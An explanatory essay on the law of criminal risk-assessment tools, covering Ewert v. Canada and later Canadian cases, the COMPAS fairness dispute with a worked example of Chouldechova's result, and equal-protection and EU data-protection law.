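Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of three Indigenous peoples that Canada's constitution recognises, is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. In April 2000 he began complaining to the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, about the tools its staff used to assess him. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) lists five: a psychopathy checklist (the PCL-R), two guides for predicting violence (VRAG and SORAG), and two tools that mainly concern sexual reoffending (Static-99 and VRS-SO). Staff considered the results when they set his security level, refused him escorted trips outside prison and decided whether to recommend parole.

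The developers had built and tested these tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service admitted that it knew of no research validating them for Indigenous prisoners. It promised to get an independent opinion and didn't. In 2005 it closed his complaint because a review of its tools was under way, and the courts then dismissed his first case as premature for the same reason. When his second case reached trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished the research.

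At that trial the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools were more likely than not to work differently, to some degree, for Indigenous people. He couldn't say whether the bias was small enough to tolerate or "profound and intolerable". The trial judge found for Ewert and temporarily barred the service from using the results on him. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision because Ewert had not proved that the tools were likely to produce false results.

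### Why he won under the statute and lost under the Charter

Section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices applied this duty to risk scores. The government had argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, and that a score can predict well or badly but can't be accurate or inaccurate. Justice Richard Wagner replied that the government valued these tools because scientists could validate them, which was all the more reason to require the service to check them.

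Ewert had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the tools were wrong, but he did not have to prove that they were. In practice, he had to give the service a reason to doubt them. The service had known of the concerns since 2000. It had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it could have tested these too. The majority also relied on a principle in the same statute that prison policies must respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people.

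Ewert had to prove more under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution. Under section 7, which protects liberty and security of the person, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk. A tool that predicts less well for one group can still have that connection. Under section 15, which protects equality, he had to show that the tools had actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment. Hart's evidence showed only that they might have. All nine justices rejected both claims.

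Justices Malcolm Rowe and Suzanne Côté dissented on the statute. They read "information" as facts such as age, criminal record and behaviour in prison, so the service had only to record Ewert's scores correctly. In their view, a prisoner who objects to how staff made a decision should ask a court to review it. But Ewert had already tried judicial review, and the courts had told him to wait. Under the dissent's reading, a prisoner could correct the input data but not question the tool's validity for people like him. The next subsection of the Act gives this reading some support, because it lets prisoners seek corrections to the facts on their file.

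The Supreme Court declared that the service had broken its duty. To keep using the tools, the service had at least to research whether and how far they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them or change how it used them. The court did not restore the trial judge's ban. Its declaration also did not cancel any decision about Ewert, who would have to start a new case to overturn one.

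### What has happened in the prisons since

Some of the research now exists. Public Safety Canada's *Research Summary* describes an evaluation by Seung Lee, Karl Hanson and Julie Blais in response to the ruling. Nussbaum (2023), in *Risk's Relations*, reports that they found Static-99R, an updated version of one of Ewert's five tools, similarly accurate for Indigenous and white people. They did not support continued use of a related tool, Static-2002R, without further research. Hanson co-developed the original Static-99, so he had some interest in the result. A 2018 study by Mark Olver and colleagues tested the VRS-SO. Among men with similar scores and progress in treatment, Indigenous men had higher rates of violent reoffending after release, which suggests that the scores, if anything, underestimated how many new charges or convictions they would receive.

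Nussbaum concludes that later research has shown Ewert's tools to be valid, but the two studies she cites cover only two of the five. It is unclear whether the Correctional Service of Canada has completed research on the other three. According to Indigenous Watchdog, the prison ombudsman had recommended that the service bring in independent experts in 2019–20 to test every tool it used on Indigenous people. Six years after the judgment, the Office of the Correctional Investigator's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) still criticised the service's "(in)actions". After that report recommended better communication about the research, the service published its *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025).

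Parliament gave Indigenous prisoners a more direct argument in 2019. When the service makes decisions about an Indigenous prisoner, section 79.1 of the Act now requires it to consider the history that has put so many Indigenous people in prison. In assessing risk, it may consider that history only if doing so could lower the person's risk level. An Indigenous prisoner whose score rose because of an unstable childhood could therefore argue that the service had broken this rule by using part of that history to raise their risk level.

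Aileen Michel relies partly on this section in a proposed class action over the Custody Rating Scale, which was not among Ewert's five tools. The service has used the scale since 1991 to help set security levels. Both parts of the scale count "street stability", which covers work, education, family relationships and housing. Michel alleges that the scale rates Indigenous women as more dangerous than they are, and that the service has known this since 2004.

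A lower court refused to let the class action go ahead, partly because wardens decide each security level individually. The Federal Court of Appeal (2025) agreed that Michel's lawyers had described the equality claim in too little detail, but gave them another chance. It held that a tool might discriminate against a group even if it did not harm every member. This matters for Michel because the service had at times given her a lower security level than her score indicated. The government accepts that Indigenous women receive higher security levels overall but disputes that the scale overclassifies them, and no court has yet decided whether it does.

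### How criminal courts have applied *Ewert*

Most of the criminal cases concern dangerous offenders, people with a pattern of serious violent or sexual crime whom a Canadian judge can imprison indefinitely. The prison service's statutory duty doesn't bind a sentencing judge, so defendants cite *Ewert* as a reason to distrust the scores that experts present.

In *R. v. Gracie* (2019), the defendant argued that the ruling undermined the experts' assessments of him, but the Ontario Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his designation and indefinite sentence. Nussbaum cites the case as an example of courts accepting scores when experts put them in context. In Gracie's case, the context included his criminal record, a personality disorder and his failure to take part in a comprehensive treatment programme. Such context is a fair answer to the defendant's argument if the other evidence is strong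 and independent of the score, but a weaker one if the tool has already counted the same criminal record.

The fullest discussion is in *R. v. Natomagan* (2022), where the Alberta Court of Appeal found that the tools were prone to overestimating the risk posed by Indigenous people. Police had charged Indigenous people disproportionately often, which inflated the reoffending rates behind the predictions. The court told judges to find out how such discrimination affects a tool and to minimise its effect on the sentence. It gave the scores less weight in Ashton Natomagan's case but still replaced his 20-year sentence with an indefinite one, because the rest of the evidence convinced it that he was dangerous. The Supreme Court of Canada (2023) declined to hear his appeal.

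Silver (2022), in *If Not Now, When?*, calls this a pyrrhic victory. She argues that giving a biased score less weight understates the problem, and that judges might exclude such scores because their prejudicial effect could outweigh their value as evidence. But the Criminal Code requires an assessment before a dangerous-offender hearing, so she wants Parliament to allow other kinds of evidence in place of the tools. Her proposal might not have changed Natomagan's sentence, because the court had other reasons for it.

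Experts can answer the objection more easily if researchers have tested their tools on Indigenous people. The judge who sentenced Michel Bouvier in 2021 accepted that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous people, but still used them because experts had validated them on Indigenous people in Canada or developed them in an institution that held many Indigenous men. He also disregarded Bouvier's childhood misconduct and petty offences that over-policing might explain. Bouvier argued on appeal that the tools were not validated, but the Alberta Court of Appeal found that the judge had examined what they measured and how (Hill, 2025, *Alberta Court of Appeal tasked with measuring manageable vs. unmanageable risk*).

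A related argument did help the defendant in *R. v. Keenatch* (2019). A psychiatrist had rated Keenatch, a member of the Big River First Nation, as a moderate to high risk of violence. The Saskatchewan judge found that the prison service had not adapted its programmes to Keenatch's partial fetal alcohol syndrome, and cited *Ewert* on the service's wider failings. The judge refused to declare him a dangerous offender and imposed 30 months in prison and six years of supervision. Because the service had denied Keenatch a fair chance to lower his score, he did not need to show that it was wrong.

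### COMPAS in Broward County

*Natomagan* raises a problem that validation studies can miss, because a tool may correctly predict charges that partly reflect uneven policing. The same problem arises throughout the American debate about COMPAS.

In 2016 Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The tool's mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones. Among people who faced no new charges, it had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did face new charges, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48 per cent of white defendants.

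Northpointe, the developer, replied that July with an analysis by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, which grouped defendants by score instead of by outcome. Among those COMPAS had rated medium or high risk, 37 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend. On this measure, the label was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants. The tool also ranked people by risk about equally well within each group.

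Both sets of percentages came from almost the same data, and later researchers disagreed mainly about what the percentages meant. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp wrote in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the journalists had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample. Correcting the error lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45 to 36 per cent but left the racial gap in false positives almost unchanged.

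ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were more likely to get a higher score even after it adjusted for age, sex and criminal record. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that ProPublica had modelled the effect of age wrongly, so the apparent effect of race might partly reflect age. The formula was secret, so they could only infer how it used age.

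In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether people could predict reoffending better than COMPAS. They gave volunteers recruited online short descriptions of Broward defendants that left out race. The volunteers' pooled answers were right 67 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. The volunteers also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. A formula using only age and number of past convictions did as well as the volunteers. Racial gaps like these can arise without anyone knowing a defendant's race and without a complicated formula.

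### Why both sides could be right

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people later reoffend, and in the second, 300 do. In each group, the tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People who don't | 500 | 700 |
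| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of those flagged who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 17% |

The tool looks fair by Northpointe's measure and unfair by ProPublica's. If Mr Pruitt, the invented defendant, would not have reoffended, his chance of wrongly receiving a high score would be 40 per cent if he belonged to the first group and about 17 per cent if he belonged to the second.

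Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s the share of reoffenders the tool flags, then:

share of non-reoffenders flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

Here v and s are the same in both groups, so the last two terms multiply to 0.4 for each. The first term is 1 for the first group and about 0.43 for the second, so the results are 40 per cent and 17 per cent respectively. If p differs, the results must differ too, unless the tool makes no false positives or flags no reoffenders.

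A court could order equal false-positive rates, but something else would have to change. Lowering the first group's rate to 17 per cent while keeping 60 per cent of its flags correct would mean flagging only about 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders, instead of 300. Raising the second group's rate to 40 per cent would mean wrongly flagging another 160 people, which would help nobody. Either change would also require a separate cut-off for each group. If the groups were races, this would be explicit racial classification, which US courts almost never allow.

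Better prediction would reduce the gap. If 90 per cent of flagged people reoffended, the rates would be about 7 and 3 per cent. No current tool comes close, so a court can more realistically limit what happens to people with high scores. An extra phone call from a pretrial officer harms someone wrongly flagged far less than jail does.

So a gap in false-positive rates does not by itself show that a tool's formula is flawed. But passing Northpointe's test doesn't prove that a tool is fair either. Suppose 500 people in each group actually commit new offences, and police arrest all 500 in the first group but only 300 in the second. The records would match the table. The tool would pass Northpointe's test while flagging 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second, although the same number in each group had reoffended.

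A defendant has a better case with evidence that people with the same score reoffend at different rates in different groups. If 60 per cent of white people with a score of 8 reoffended but only 40 per cent of Black people did, the tool would be exaggerating Black defendants' risk. This is close to what Ewert suspected. If the rates are the same, a defendant can still challenge the records, as the Natomagan court did, or argue that the consequences of a high score are too severe for such an uncertain prediction. Those arguments usually need evidence from outside the tool, such as data on policing.

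### Why equal-protection claims are hard to win

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws, but unequal results are usually not enough to prove a violation. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants failed a written test for police recruits far more often than white applicants. The US Supreme Court held that they also had to show a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia presented a study showing that killers of white victims were much more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black victims. He lost, five votes to four, because he could not prove that anyone had discriminated in his case.

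Most risk tools don't use race as a factor, so a defendant bringing an American equal-protection claim would have to show that the agency chose the tool in order to disadvantage a racial group. Knowing about the effect isn't enough, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) that a government must act "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Ewert won largely because the prison service had known of the concerns for years and done nothing, but under American law that history would be at most weak evidence of intent. Canadian equality law doesn't require intent, and Ewert's Charter claim failed for lack of evidence about the tools' effects.

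A tool that counted race would almost certainly be unconstitutional. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court let Duane Buck challenge his Texas death sentence on the ground that his lawyer had represented him badly. The lawyer had called a psychologist who treated being Black as a factor that raised the risk of future violence.

The law professor Sonja Starr focused on the factors that tools use openly. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she argued that sentencing people partly by sex, employment, education or family background is unconstitutional, even if the statistics are correct. Courts require a strong justification for treating men and women differently and have rejected group averages as one. For her argument about poverty, she relied on *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), which stops judges from jailing people on probation simply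 because they can't afford a fine.

She also argued that the tools would fail any demanding test of their usefulness. They predict poorly for individuals, and states had not shown that the tools do better than judges or than tools without these factors. They also estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, but a judge choosing between two and four years needs to know how much crime the extra two years would prevent.

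Starr's argument is stronger on sex than on poverty, because the Supreme Court lets states treat rich and poor differently for almost any rational reason, except in special situations like *Bearden*'s. Even there, a state can reply that a tool ignoring sex would overestimate women's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a version of that reply in *Loomis*, though the defendant had not brought an equal-protection claim. No prominent ruling seems to have struck down a risk tool on Starr's grounds.

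Federal civil-rights law offers little more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers agencies that receive federal money, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) individuals cannot sue under it over unintended effects. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own rules against such effects. State law can offer more. California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants use statistics about charges, convictions and sentences without proving intent to discriminate. A defendant could try to use it if high scores had led to longer sentences for Black people in a county.

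### The European ban on discriminatory profiling

Article 11(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive bans profiling that "results in discrimination", so a defendant in the EU would not have to prove intent. EU law also treats a neutral practice as discriminatory if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Washington's police applicants would have had a much better chance under this rule.

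But the Directive doesn't specify which result counts. A defendant could rely on false-positive rates and the government on Northpointe's measure, predictive value. The two measures would conflict before the EU Court of Justice for the same mathematical reason as in Florida. The government would probably argue that equal predictive value justifies any difference in false positives.

Ewert would probably have lost under Article 11(3), because he could show only that the tools might discriminate. A prisoner in his position would do better with Article 4 of the Directive, which requires personal data to be accurate and requires the controller to show that it complies. That is close to the Canadian duty, because it makes the agency answer for its failure to check.

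The government's best reply would be recital 30, which resembles the Canadian dissent. Under it, statements in judicial proceedings can reflect a person's subjective perception, and accuracy then means only that someone really made the statement. The recital fits a probation officer's opinion of a man's attitude better than a statistical score, which agencies present as objective. If a foreign-born prisoner in Catalonia asked for evidence that RisCanvi, the prison service's tool, works for foreign prisoners, and the service had never checked, he could argue that the service had not demonstrated the tool's accuracy. This argument is untested in court.
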